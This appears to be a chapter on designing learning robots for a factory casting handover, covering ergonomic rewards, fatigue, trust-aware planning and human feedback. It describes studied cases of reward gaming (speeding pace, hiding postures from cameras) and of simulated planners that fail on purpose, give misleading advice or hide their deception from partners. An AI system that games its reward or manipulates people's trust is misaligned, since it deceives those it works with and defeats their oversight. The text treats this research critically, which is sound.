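The reward also depends on how the joint scores are combined. *Postural Virtual Fixtures for Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies* (2026) gives each joint a RULA-based factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors. A single high-risk joint brings the whole score to 0, so a comfortable elbow cannot make up for a badly bent back. But if two joints are at 0, correcting only one leaves the score at 0, which recreates the flat stretch that smooth scores are supposed to remove.

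### Strain that builds up over a shift

Posture scores describe a single moment. Hita-Gutiérrez and colleagues note that REBA does not account for how long a posture lasts or how often it recurs during the day. This limitation matters in the handover example.

A 4 kg casting weighs about 39 newtons. If the operator's shoulders are directly above the ankles, the operator must resist a turning force of about 24 newton-metres when the casting is 60 cm away and 12 when it is 30 cm away, not counting the weight of the arms. At 60 castings an hour, the improved handover at 30 cm halves the hourly total from 1,440 newton-metres to 720. If the team then lets the robot deliver 120 castings an hour, the total returns to 1,440. The REBA score is still 2, because REBA adds a point for repetition only above four movements a minute, or 240 an hour.

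The break-even point depends on the rule for adding up the load. Coenen and colleagues squared the load on the lower back before adding it up. If the team did the same for the shoulder, the gain would last until the robot reached 240 castings an hour. The specialist has to choose the rule, because at 150 an hour the operator is better off under the squared rule but not under the other.

Fatigue models also account for recovery. *Tired Actor* (2026), which trains animated characters that get tired, divides a muscle's capacity into resting, active and fatigued shares. In models of this kind, the fatigued share changes as follows:

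change in fatigued share = F × active share − R × fatigued share

F is the rate at which working muscle tires, and R is the rate at which it recovers. Over a long, steady shift, fatigue and recovery balance, so the average fatigued share of muscle is F/R times the average active share. If active muscle is proportional to load and each handover takes the same time, 120 easy handovers an hour are as tiring as 60 hard ones with twice the load. In the model, muscles also recover faster at rest, and a faster pace leaves less rest, so the break-even point would be below 120.

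A reward can easily encourage this faster pace. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each casting, minus a tenth of the REBA score. The improved handover then earns 0.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the old one. At 60 castings an hour, the improved handover earns the robot 48 points, and at 120 it earns 96. The penalty encourages a better position, but the robot still gains from delivering another casting whenever the penalty is less than 1 point.

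The team could add a penalty that grows faster than the number of castings. If it subtracts the square of the hourly shoulder load divided by 21,600, the robot nets 24 points at 60 castings an hour and nothing at 120. I chose that divisor

 to make 60 an hour the best pace, and no injury study supplies the right value. A simpler solution is to keep the pace out of the policy's control, as the team's rule about a new lifting calculation above 60 an hour already does.

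### Learning systems that use fatigue

A policy can respond to a worker's fatigue only if fatigue is part of the state. Otherwise, it will treat the seventh hour of a shift like the first. The team should also penalize the robot as fatigue builds up, because discounting would shrink a single penalty at the end of the shift to almost nothing.

*Tired Actor* adds a fatigue term to a reward for completing the task and moving naturally. Training starts from random levels of fatigue, with random rates of tiring and recovery, and includes extra practice at high fatigue. The same approach could prepare a robot for partners who tire differently, but the paper's characters don't work alongside a robot.

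*Synergy Over Spiral* (2025) models a warehouse worker and a robot that chooses a low or high level of collaboration. The robot receives a reward for the items picked and a large penalty if the worker's accumulated fatigue passes a threshold. Fatigue below the threshold carries no penalty, so the robot could keep a worker just under the limit all day.

Other systems move work from the person to the robot. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one that estimates fatigue from energy use, gives tasks to the robot when fatigue exceeds a safe limit, and returns them once the person recovers. Another tracks fatigue separately for six joints, so a worker with a tired shoulder can still do a task that mainly uses the elbow. For teams with several workers, *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration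 and Future Perspectives* (2025) discusses schedules that minimise either the whole team's fatigue or one individual's. Minimising the team's total could mean giving most of the heavy work to the strongest person, who may consider that unfair.

The most detailed models simulate individual muscles. OpenSim, the standard software, is too slow for much reinforcement learning, according to *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), but faster simulators have made such training practical. *UniExo* (2026) trains a simulated walking body with 80 muscle units alongside the controller of an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that assists the hips, so that each adapts to the other. Its software runs thousands of copies of the simulation at once, at about 37,000 steps a second. In *Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control* (2026), a simulated upper body with 126 muscles learns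 from a reward that balances accurate movement against muscle effort.

*Embodied Human Simulation for Quantitative Design and Analysis of Interactive Robotics* (2026) uses a full-body model to simulate a robot's user and applies random pushes during training so that the model learns to handle outside forces. A casting team could use such a model to compare thousands of simulated handovers before anyone lifts a casting. The team would still have to decide what to reward, and *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* lists designing that objective among the field's open challenges.

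### What the scores can predict

In *Systematic Comparison of OWAS, RULA, and REBA Based on a Literature Review*, Kee (2022) found that 13 of 14 validation studies of RULA and 7 of 8 of REBA gave favourable results. Most compared the scores with discomfort, expert opinion, muscle activity or symptoms that workers reported. Only one, Kee's own, compared them with disorders diagnosed by doctors, and it found that RULA's action levels agreed with the diagnoses in 44.8 per cent of comparisons and REBA's in 22.1 per cent.

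These percentages are weaker evidence against the scores than they seem. In this type of analysis, the figure is normally the share of pairs, one case with a disorder and one without, in which the score ranks the case with the disorder as riskier. Ties do not count as agreement, and a scale with only a few levels produces many ties. Still, the result gives little support for treating a one-point drop in REBA as a known reduction in injuries.

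The two tools also give different results. In 30 of 36 studies, RULA rated the work as riskier than REBA did, so a robot might learn a different handover depending on which tool the engineer picked. Neither includes recovery time, vibration or individual differences. A newer tool, LEBA, may do better. *Comparison of LEBA and RULA Based on Postural Load Criteria* (Kee, 2022) found that LEBA predicted disorders more accurately than RULA.

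### Errors in tracking the body

Human raters often disagree when a joint is near the border between two bands. In one study that Kee reviewed, 50 newly trained raters agreed on REBA scores only about half the time. Camera measurements have the same problem. If a camera measures a 21-degree bend as 19 degrees, the robot gets a reward for an improvement that never happened. With a smooth score, the same error changes the reward only slightly.

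Larger errors arise when the camera cannot see part of the body or judge its depth. In *Occlusion-Robust Multi-Sensory Posture Estimation in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues (2022) recorded eight people moving the handle of a remote-control robot. For each task, they compared the highest RULA score from each estimation method with the score from a 12-camera motion-capture system. A single camera matched the motion-capture score in 22 per cent of cases. Adding the position of the robot's handle, which showed where the hand was, raised the match rate to 75 per cent.

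The casting robot could use the same method, but only while the operator is holding a casting that is still in the gripper. Once the gripper opens, the arm's position no longer indicates where her hands are. In the experiment, participants were seated, and the researchers assumed an upright neck and trunk when calculating the scores. A standing operator who leans and twists would be harder to track.

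### Workers of different sizes and health

An operator whose shoulders are 130 cm high has to raise her upper arms to about 100 degrees to reach the old handover at 150 cm. Her upper-arm posture is one band worse than her taller colleague's, but her REBA score is also 4 because the third table gives both postures the same value. A robot that learned from the final score would get no signal to treat the two operators differently.

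Simulations suggest that a policy trained on one body can fail badly on others. In *MyoAcross* (2026), a policy that learned to move a generic muscle-driven body completed 8 per cent of its movements on 31 bodies of other shapes. A policy trained on varied bodies, with each body's shape as an input, completed 99 per cent. This shows that a team should not rely on a single average worker as its virtual test subject, although it does not show how a handover robot would perform, because these policies controlled the simulated people themselves.

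A worker's health is harder to include in the reward than their height. The organisers of a workshop at IROS (2023), a robotics conference, wrote that traditional models of the body tend to be reliable but difficult to personalise, and hoped that robot learning would help. Amani and Akhavian suggest adjusting the points to a worker's medical history, though they say this needs validation. The factory would also have to hold that history. The casting team could instead let operators raise or lower the handover within the lifting limit, so that someone with a sore shoulder can choose a better height without giving a reason.

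### Better scores without fewer injuries

A learning algorithm will exploit any gap between the score and the strain it represents. The faster pace is one example. The robot could also learn to present castings where the fixture hides a bent wrist from the camera, or to reduce the load on the arms by making the operator step and turn more. RULA would miss much of that extra work because it covers the legs poorly. Even a real improvement in posture can make the work more repetitive. If the robot always delivers to the best point, the operator makes the same movement 480 times a shift and loads the same tissues each time.

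The team can guard against this by keeping some measures out of the reward. It could record muscle activity from a few operators before and after retraining, and ask all operators at the end of the shift where they ache. Li and colleagues used muscle recordings as this kind of check in the drilling experiment. Injury records matter most, but they accumulate slowly. If the posture score improves while operators report more shoulder pain, the specialist should withdraw approval of the reward and watch the station again.

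## Putting trust into the robot's decisions without manipulating people

Even a well-placed handover can fail if the operator trusts the arm too little or too much. An engineer can have the robot estimate the operator's trust and use that estimate when it plans. But a planner that predicts how each action changes trust may change it in ways the operator would object to. Three research groups have seen planners do this in simulation.

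### A model of trust and intervention

The table-clearing robot of Chen and colleagues represents its partner's trust as a number from 1 to 7, which it has to infer. Their model, the trust-POMDP, assumes that trust changes after each object as follows:

new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation

The values of a and b depend on the outcome, such as a successful move of a bottle or the person taking over the glass. Chen and colleagues estimated them from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. To illustrate with invented values, if a is 0.8 and b is 1.4 for a success, trust of 3 rises to 3.8, but trust of 6 rises only to 6.2. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.3 for a failure, trust of 3 falls to 2.4 and trust of 6 falls to 4.5. In the real data too, people with little trust gained the most from a success, and people with a lot of trust lost the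 most from a failure. When participants stepped in, their trust stayed level or fell slightly.

The model then turns trust into a prediction of whether the person will intervene. A given level of trust implies an estimate, p, of the robot's chance of success with each object. For the wine glass, with its 3 points for a success and 9 lost for a drop, the expected score from letting the robot try is:

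3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9

This beats the 0 points for stepping in only if p is above 75 per cent. People do not follow this rule exactly, so Chen and colleagues use the noisy-choice model, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

| Person's estimate of the robot's success with the glass | Expected points from letting it try | Predicted chance of letting it try |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | 5% |
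| 60% | −1.8 | 14% |
| 75% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 86% |
| 100% | 3.0 | 95% |

The formula works less well when little is at stake. A bottle is worth only 1 point, so the model predicts that somebody who is certain the robot will succeed will still take the bottle away from it 27 per cent of the time. In the experiments, people let the robot move the bottles even when they had little trust in it. Including trust in the model made it fit the data slightly better, but also added parameters. People differed so much that neither version fitted well.

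Finally, the planner searches for the best order for picking up the objects. It weighs the points each action is likely to earn against the action's effect on trust, which influences whether the person intervenes later. Suppose the robot never drops anything, and the person puts its chance of moving the glass safely at 60 per cent at first and 90 per cent after watching it move three bottles safely. If the robot starts with the glass, the person lets it try 14 per cent of the time, so the glass earns 0.43 points on average. If the robot leaves the glass until the end, the glass earns 2.57 points on average.

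### Two experiments with a reliable robot

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment, 201 people again watched videos, and they stepped in 31 per cent less often for the glass and 54 per cent less often for the can of fish with the trust-aware robot. With a real arm and 20 people, interventions fell by 71 per cent for the glass, and nobody stepped in for the can. The trust-aware teams scored significantly more points in both experiments.

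On average, participants' trust in the trust-aware robot and the other robot did not differ significantly. Early successes affected trust more than later ones, so people who let the other robot move the glass at the start immediately trusted it much more. The trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the glass when its partner was likely to allow it.

The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention was a mistake and more trust could only help. Chen and colleagues also did not test a robot that followed the fixed rule "start with the bottles", which might have done just as well without estimating trust. A casting team could try a similar rule first, by having a new arm deliver light, blunt parts slowly before it moves on to castings.

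### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should always step in. They let the robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

The planner then had the robot reach for the can first, to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person stepped in, trust was already low and did not need to be reduced. If the person let the robot continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to take over when it reached for the glass.

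The robot gives up 0.9 points by failing with all three bottles and loses 7.8 points each time it attempts the glass. Failing with the bottles is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person allows the glass attempt by more than 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, that chance would have to fall by 38 percentage points.

A second planner, which maximised trust instead of the team's score, started with the glass. Trust was lowest at the start, so the person was likely to step in and never see the robot fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the one that maximised the score. The gap is small for a task in which breaking a glass loses 9 points, and no real people took part, but it shows that maximising trust can lower the team's score.

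Both planners did badly because they had no good options. The simulated robot had to reach for every object, and the real arm it was based on could not speak. If the simulated robot had been able to ask the person to take the glass, and had then moved everything else successfully, the team would have earned up to 2.9 points. An engineer should therefore check whether the robot can convey the same information honestly before accepting deliberate failure.

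In safety-critical work, deliberate failure is hard to defend even when it raises the robot's score. The casting team's hard limit on the gripper already rules out dropping a casting. A harmless staged failure, such as fumbling with an empty gripper, would still put false entries in the records that the technician uses to find faults. It would also teach the operator to doubt the robot at tasks it does well. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number, so their robot makes people doubt it with bottles, which it handles well, to make them doubt it with glass.

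The person may also find out that the robot failed on purpose. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect a robot to deceive them, so in their model trust depends only on how capable the robot seems. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) separates failures of ability from failures of integrity, in which the robot breaks rules or promises. An operator who learns that a failure was deliberate has a reason to doubt the robot's integrity, but Chen and colleagues' model does not account for this doubt.

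People learn from seeing a robot fail, and they can do so without being deceived. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) proposes structured first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they work with it unsupervised. It also suggests movements that show what a robot cannot do, and plain statements of how reliable it is. During training, the casting team could tell the operators what they are about to see, then stage a late release with a foam block.

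### When misleading advice scores better

Robots that give advice can manipulate people more directly. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. The reward subtracts points for injury and delay:

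| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | −61 | −110 |
| No threat | −50 | −6 |

Gear is the better choice if the chance of a threat is above about 47 per cent.

The simulation treats trust as a probability. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the same kind of update clearly. (The equation printed in the earlier paper appears to have success and failure the wrong way round.) Two running totals, α and β, record the person's good and bad experiences:

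expected trust = α / (α + β)

Good advice adds a fixed amount to α, and bad advice adds a fixed amount to β. Guo and colleagues set these amounts to 10 and 20. If α is 100 and β is 50, trust starts at 0.67, then rises to 0.69 after good advice or falls to 0.59 after bad advice.

The ratio between the two amounts strongly affects long-run trust. Under these values, trust in a robot whose advice is right 90 per cent of the time would settle at 0.82, which implies that people end up trusting such a robot too little. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which failures lower trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. At that ratio, trust would settle at 0.86.

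Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about how people act when they do not trust a robot's advice. Under the disuse model, the person ignores the advice and relies on their own information. Under the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

The second assumption gives the robot a reason to mislead. Suppose a threat is 90 per cent likely and trust is one third, so the person follows the advice a third of the time and otherwise does the opposite. If the robot honestly recommends the gear, the average loss is 86 points. If it advises against the gear, the person will probably wear it, and the average loss falls to 73. That advice will probably also turn out to be wrong, which lowers trust further and makes misleading advice more effective at the next site. Guo and colleagues found this feedback loop. When trust was low, the robot acted to lower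 it further, because its reward covered only injury and time.

They corrected the behaviour with an extra term:

reward = task reward + λ × (1 if trust rises, otherwise 0)

The weight λ starts at about 30 points and shrinks to almost nothing by the fifteenth site. In the example above, honest advice at the first site has a 90 per cent chance of earning the bonus, and misleading advice has a 10 per cent chance. That difference is worth 24 points, more than the 13 points that misleading the person would save. But at the last site the bonus is negligible, and the robot still misled a distrustful partner.

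The bonus barely increased the average loss when the person trusted the robot from the start. When trust started at one third and the person actually did the opposite, the bonus raised the average loss for a robot with accurate sensors from 768 points to 833 and final trust from 0.22 to 0.35.

Assuming that people will do the opposite of what the robot advises is also risky. When the robot expected this but the person ignored its advice, the team lost 809 points without the bonus and 763 with it. When the robot correctly expected to be ignored, the team lost only 711 points and the robot had no incentive to mislead anyone. Guo and colleagues cite research in which people used reverse psychology on each other, but they tested no human participants, so their results don't show how many workers would respond to a robot's safety advice this way.

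The bonus may work largely because it defined a rise in trust as the robot's recommendation matching what was found at the site, which made it a reward for accurate advice. A bonus based on how much trust people report could have a very different effect. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated from people's behaviour how trust responds to what a robot tells them after a failure. A long explanation was best at repairing low trust, but denial was best at preventing the loss of trust. Maximising trust could therefore lead a planner to deny the robot's failures.

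### Manipulation that stays hidden

Later researchers made the trust term depend on the situation. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated the card game Cheat, in which a player puts cards face down and may lie about what they are. The robot knows whether the opponent is lying and advises its partner whether to challenge the opponent. If the partner challenges, the cards are turned over and the partner learns whether the advice was good. Otherwise the cards stay hidden and trust does not change.

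Yu and colleagues trained one policy on the team's score alone, one with estimated trust always added to the reward, and one with trust added only when it was below one half. They then counted how often each policy successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful partner:

| Reward | Misleading advice that the cards exposed | Misleading advice that stayed hidden | Partner's correct decisions overall |
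|---|---|---|---|
| Team score only | 3,484 | 454 | 74% |
| Score plus trust at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 | 68% |
| Score plus trust when it is low | 192 | 1,468 | 63% |

The last policy misled its partner less than half as often as the first, but the partner could not discover 88 per cent of its misleading advice. Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and performance. It is a concern for safety-critical work, because the trust term penalised only the deception that the partner discovered. The policy also did little to help the team. Random advice led to correct decisions 61 per cent of the time. When trust was low, the partner was right 42 per cent of the time with this policy and 53 per cent with random advice.

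The team could deal with the problem more directly by setting a hard limit that requires the robot always to recommend the action it estimates is best for the person, however the person is likely to respond. This would also cover the last site of a mission and the cards that nobody turns over, where a bonus for trust has no effect.

An honest robot would perform worse if people really did the opposite of what it recommended. In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, a robot that did not expect reverse psychology lost 878 points with such a partner, 14 per cent more than the manipulative robot. The team could try to reduce that loss by showing the person the evidence behind the advice. An engineer can test for manipulation by changing only the robot's estimate of trust and checking that the recommendation stays the same.

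### Matching the person's priorities

A person may distrust a robot's advice because the two have different priorities. Soldiers, for example, differ in how much risk of injury they would accept to finish sooner. Bhat and Shi tested whether people trust a robot more when it adopts their priorities, which researchers call value alignment.

The participants searched a virtual town of 40 sites three times. At each site, a system recommended whether to send for an armoured robot, which took about 15 seconds to arrive. Anyone who met a gunman without the robot lost 5 points of health. One version of the system used its own fixed weights for health and time and assumed that the participant shared them. Another learned the participant's weights to predict their choices, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third, adaptive version learned the participant's weights and based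 its recommendations on them.

The system learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning and included trust in the calculation. This matters because a person may follow advice out of trust without agreeing with it. Suppose the system recommends the armoured robot to a partner whose trust is 0.7, and is unsure whether the partner, left alone, would choose that robot 80 per cent of the time or only 20 per cent. If the partner follows the advice, the evidence favours 80 per cent by only 1.2 to 1, because a trusting person would probably have complied anyway. If the partner refuses, the evidence favours 20 per cent by 4 to 1. A system that left out trust would treat compliance as equally strong evidence for 80 per cent, and could mistake a trusting novice for someone who shares its priorities.

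In the first experiment, with 30 people, the system started with a good estimate of people's priorities, drawn from earlier participants. Adapting to each person made no significant difference to trust, which averaged between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three versions. People said they would rely less on the adaptive version than on the one that learned nothing (3.7 against 4.3 out of 7). Bhat and Shi suggest that small adjustments made the adaptive version harder to predict.

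The second experiment, with 24 other people, gave the system no such estimate:

| Measure | Learned nothing | Learned but did not adapt | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Performance, weighted by the person's priorities | 46 | 49 | 52 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in performance was not. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same 24 people, offers an explanation. Participants could see the estimated threat at each site and usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices whatever the system recommended. Only the adaptive version learned to recommend what they were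 going to do anyway.

This makes the rise in trust harder to interpret. A system that repeats people's preferences back to them will seem agreeable, and neither experiment measured whether trust matched the quality of the advice. All 54 participants were students at one university, and nobody was in danger.

The 2024 paper also includes simulations in which different priorities did little harm to trust when threats were rare and much more when they were common. With equal weights on delay and injury, for instance, the system never recommended protection, because the delay always counted for more than the expected injury. A cautious person would hardly notice this in a safe town but would soon lose trust in the system in a dangerous one.

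Sharing the same priorities did not guarantee trust, however. Trust was generally low when the person and the system were both extremely cautious, because the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome. If 30 per cent of sites contain a threat, protection looks like wasted time at the other 70 per cent. Bhat and colleagues therefore suspect that complete alignment is sometimes unwise and suggest looking for a middle course.

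For the casting station, these results favour using preferences collected from several operators as the starting point for everyone. The robot could then adapt to an individual whose choices differ clearly from the rest, and announce the change so that the operator is not surprised. It should adapt only within the hard limits, because an operator paid by the piece may prefer a pace that will injure her back.

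### Estimating trust from behaviour

All these planners need an estimate of trust while people are working, but a questionnaire after every casting would be too disruptive. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, rule out pop-up surveys during dangerous missions for the same reason. They suggest observing behaviour instead, such as how often people override a robot, how closely they monitor it and how near they stand to it.

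In one experiment, 22 people each worked with two mobile robots in an area of about 200 square metres. The researchers tracked everyone's movements and deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. Changes in trust between the start and end of the mission correlated with how closely people's movements were synchronised with those of the robot they used most. One participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The correlation does not show whether trust produced the synchrony or resulted from it.

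In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had fourteen people hold a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they had been told was a hazardous chemical. The arm varied its speed, its distance from the person and its pouring height, and after each round the participants chose which of two movements inspired more trust. The study then tested whether a computer model could predict these choices from measurements such as reaction time, head movement, attention to the task and how well the speeds of hand and arm matched.

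The model was right 84 per cent of the time, but it may have been tested partly on artificial data. The experiment produced 210 comparisons, and the researchers added 630 artificial ones. They describe this step before they describe setting aside data for testing. If the test included artificial cases, the 84 per cent figure is probably too high. The researchers also do not report testing the model on people whose data had not been used to train it. Because participants compared pairs of movements, the model can predict which of two movements someone will trust more, but not whether they trust the robot too much.

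The same behaviour also meant different things in different people. One participant was more attentive to the task during movements that inspired trust and another was less attentive, so using a single rule for all operators would give a wrong trust estimate for one of them. Campagna and colleagues propose a separate weighting for each person, but have not yet used the trust estimate to control a robot during work.

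Trust can also change while the robot's behavior stays the same. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 54 people build block pyramids with a robot arm at three levels of difficulty. Participants reported more trust under the highest mental workload. A model that updates its estimate of trust only after the robot succeeds or fails would attribute this change to the robot's performance. At the casting station, an operator who stops correcting the arm late in the shift may trust it more, or may be too tired to correct it.

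Because of these ambiguities, a trust estimate should trigger only actions that do little harm if the estimate is wrong. If the operator seems wary, the arm can slow down or signal its next movement earlier. The robot should never relax a safety limit because it estimates that she trusts it. Operators should also know what the system records. The supervisor should not receive individual trust scores, because an operator who expects to be judged on them has a reason to hide her doubts.

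### Matching trust to performance

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) notes that human factors specialists have studied trust calibration since the 1980s, and it argues against efforts that aim only to increase trust. The simulations support this view. A planner that maximised trust hid its failures, and one that ignored trust misled people with low trust. When Guo and colleagues changed their simulation so that the person had more reliable information than the robot, the planner favoured lower trust in the robot.

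A team therefore needs to measure the gap between trust and performance, which an average trust score does not show. Pagliarani and colleagues describe two further qualities of trust. Resolution means that people trust a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time more than one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Specificity means that trust earned in one task does not spread to others, so someone who has seen a robot grasp reliably does not assume that it also hands objects over safely. They recommend comparing people's estimates of what a robot can do with its measured performance, and reporting overestimates and underestimates separately.

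Teams should observe how people respond to a robot as well as asking whether they trust it. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study of a home robot with obvious faults. Participants rated it less reliable and trustworthy, but still did what it asked, even when doing so affected their privacy or could not be undone. A team relying only on the low trust ratings would have been falsely reassured that these people would refuse.

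When trust is too low for a task, the team doesn't always have to raise it. Webb and Hunt aim for trust that is good enough for the situation, and one of their options is to give a person more control so that the situation requires less trust. For example, if an operator does not want the arm near her while she clears a jam, the arm can wait until she calls it back. Webb and Hunt add that decisions involving moral judgement, such as whether to stop a search to help a civilian, may require more trust than a robot can or should obtain. A person would then have to make those decisions.

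Another option is to help people decide case by case whether to trust the system. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes an indicator that learns when people should follow an AI system's advice and when they should rely on their own judgement. The indicator improved decision outcomes in data from earlier studies. Those studies involved advice on decisions, not robots, and a worker holding a casting has less time to consult an indicator.

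The casting team could start by asking the operators how many times out of 100 handovers the gripper will release cleanly at the first pull. Suppose the operators answer 95 for both dry and oily castings, while the robot's log shows 98 for dry castings and 80 for oily ones. Their trust is about right for dry castings and far too high for oily ones. Making them more suspicious in general would leave them trusting the robot too little with dry castings. The team could instead show them how the gripper behaves with oil on it, and have the arm leave oily castings on a shelf until the problem is fixed.

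If retraining raises the figure for oily castings to 97, the team should ask again. Operators who remember the old gripper may still pull too hard, and those who never noticed the problem will not know anything has changed.

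## Collecting demonstrations and feedback from people who tire, err and differ

The casting team can calculate a safe height for a handover, but only the operators know how long a pause feels right before the gripper opens, or which side they prefer the arm to come from. The robot can learn these preferences from the operators' demonstrations, corrections, ratings or comparisons. Giving this feedback takes time and attention, usually on top of their ordinary work. A human factors specialist can study robot teaching like any other job, by asking what it demands of people and which mistakes they are likely to make.

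### What each kind of feedback asks of the teacher

Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), compare the four main kinds of feedback. Applied to the casting robot, their comparison looks roughly like this:

| Feedback | What the operator does | What it asks of her | Likely problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides the arm through a whole handover | Time, physical effort and the skill to do the task with the robot's arm | Covers few situations |
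| Correction | Pushes the arm lower as it approaches | Spotting the fault and knowing the remedy | Leaves the rest of the movement unexplained |
| Rating | Presses thumbs up or thumbs down | Very little | Does not say what was wrong, and varies with her attention |
| Ranking | Puts several handovers in order | Remembering and comparing them | Does not say whether any of them is good enough |

Rankings are least useful when the options are alike or all bad. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton whose wearer has to choose between two uncomfortable ways of walking.

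The easier answers also carry less information. A thumbs up or down, or a choice between two handovers, gives the robot at most one bit, enough to halve the number of possibilities it is considering. Ranking four handovers picks one of 24 possible orders and gives up to 4.6 bits, but at 60 castings an hour the operator needs four minutes to experience all four and has to remember the first. A demonstration picks one movement from an enormous number, provided she can make the arm do what she intends.

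A robot can choose which kind of feedback to request. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a system that estimates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about the teacher's reward, then selects the most informative one. In four simulated tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than two methods that used one kind of question or a fixed sequence.

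INQUIRE can also take the teacher's effort into account, which may change the choice. Suppose a demonstration would provide 5 bits and take 50 seconds, while a rating would provide 0.8 bits and take 2 seconds. The demonstration provides more information per answer, but the rating provides four times as much per second of the operator's time. INQUIRE's simulated teachers never got tired, so a specialist would have to measure how much effort each kind of answer takes from a real operator.

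Callaghan also found that a simulated robot usually learned best when its reward had the same form as its teacher's. The operator wanted the casting at about 100 cm, but if the casting robot's reward can represent only how much "lower" matters, the robot may learn from several corrections that lower is better and keep lowering the casting. More feedback would not fix this, because the reward cannot represent a preferred height.

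### Feedback people volunteer and feedback they are asked for

The robot can ask for feedback at set times, or the operator can give it when she has something to report. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The researchers first reviewed studies of robots that learn a task from people's feedback. From 199 records published between 2020 and 2025, they kept 20 studies that involved real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot.

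Few of the 20 studies measured what a safety specialist would most want to know. Five measured satisfaction and five mental workload, but only one measured trust and one perceived safety. Eight counted the pieces of feedback people gave, but only one examined their timing. Ten studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit the robots' intended users. The review searched a single database and left out studies that measured only the robot or only the person, so there may be more evidence elsewhere.

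In an experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, people sorted the contents of crates by colour in a virtual workshop. A humanoid robot brought the crates and took them away, crossing the paths of two other robots. It stopped whenever it came within a metre of a person or another robot. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or down in a pop-up window. For 21 people, the window appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted.

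People who were prompted gave an average of 9.2 feedback responses, compared with 5.2 for those who were not. They did not report a higher mental workload or spend longer on each response.

However, about 93 per cent of the prompted responses were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the volunteered ones. People made roughly 0.6 complaints each with prompts and 1.2 without, so the volunteered responses, though fewer, contained more of the information the robot needed. In a questionnaire afterwards, people said how safe they had felt, and volunteered feedback matched those answers more closely than prompted feedback did. The difference was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95 per cent probability of being between 0.13 and 1.9, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

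Coroiu and colleagues also calculated how close the robot had come to hitting anyone in the five seconds before each response, using the inverse of the time to collision. A robot two metres away approaching at one metre a second scores 0.5, and at one metre away it scores 1. Volunteered feedback seemed to match this measure of danger to the participant slightly better than prompted feedback did, but the result was also compatible with no difference.

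The prompts might have done better with different timing and wording. They appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people were likely to be pleased with it. The question was also weak because the robot always stopped in time, so its distance was in a sense always "sufficient", even if it had made somebody uncomfortable. The participants were staff at the two sites of the institute that ran the study, and the sessions lasted at most 15 minutes. The researchers did not train a robot on the responses, so the experiment shows which feedback reflected people's feelings but not which would produce a safer robot.

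When feedback is voluntary, silence is hard to interpret. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people who gave no feedback. An operator who never complains about the arm may be content, too busy, or unaware that she can. The casting team could combine both methods. Because her hands are full, they could give her a foot pedal that saves the last ten seconds of video when pressed. The robot could also ask a more specific question during breaks, such as whether the arm had come closer than she liked since the last break.

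### Correcting for a teacher's habits

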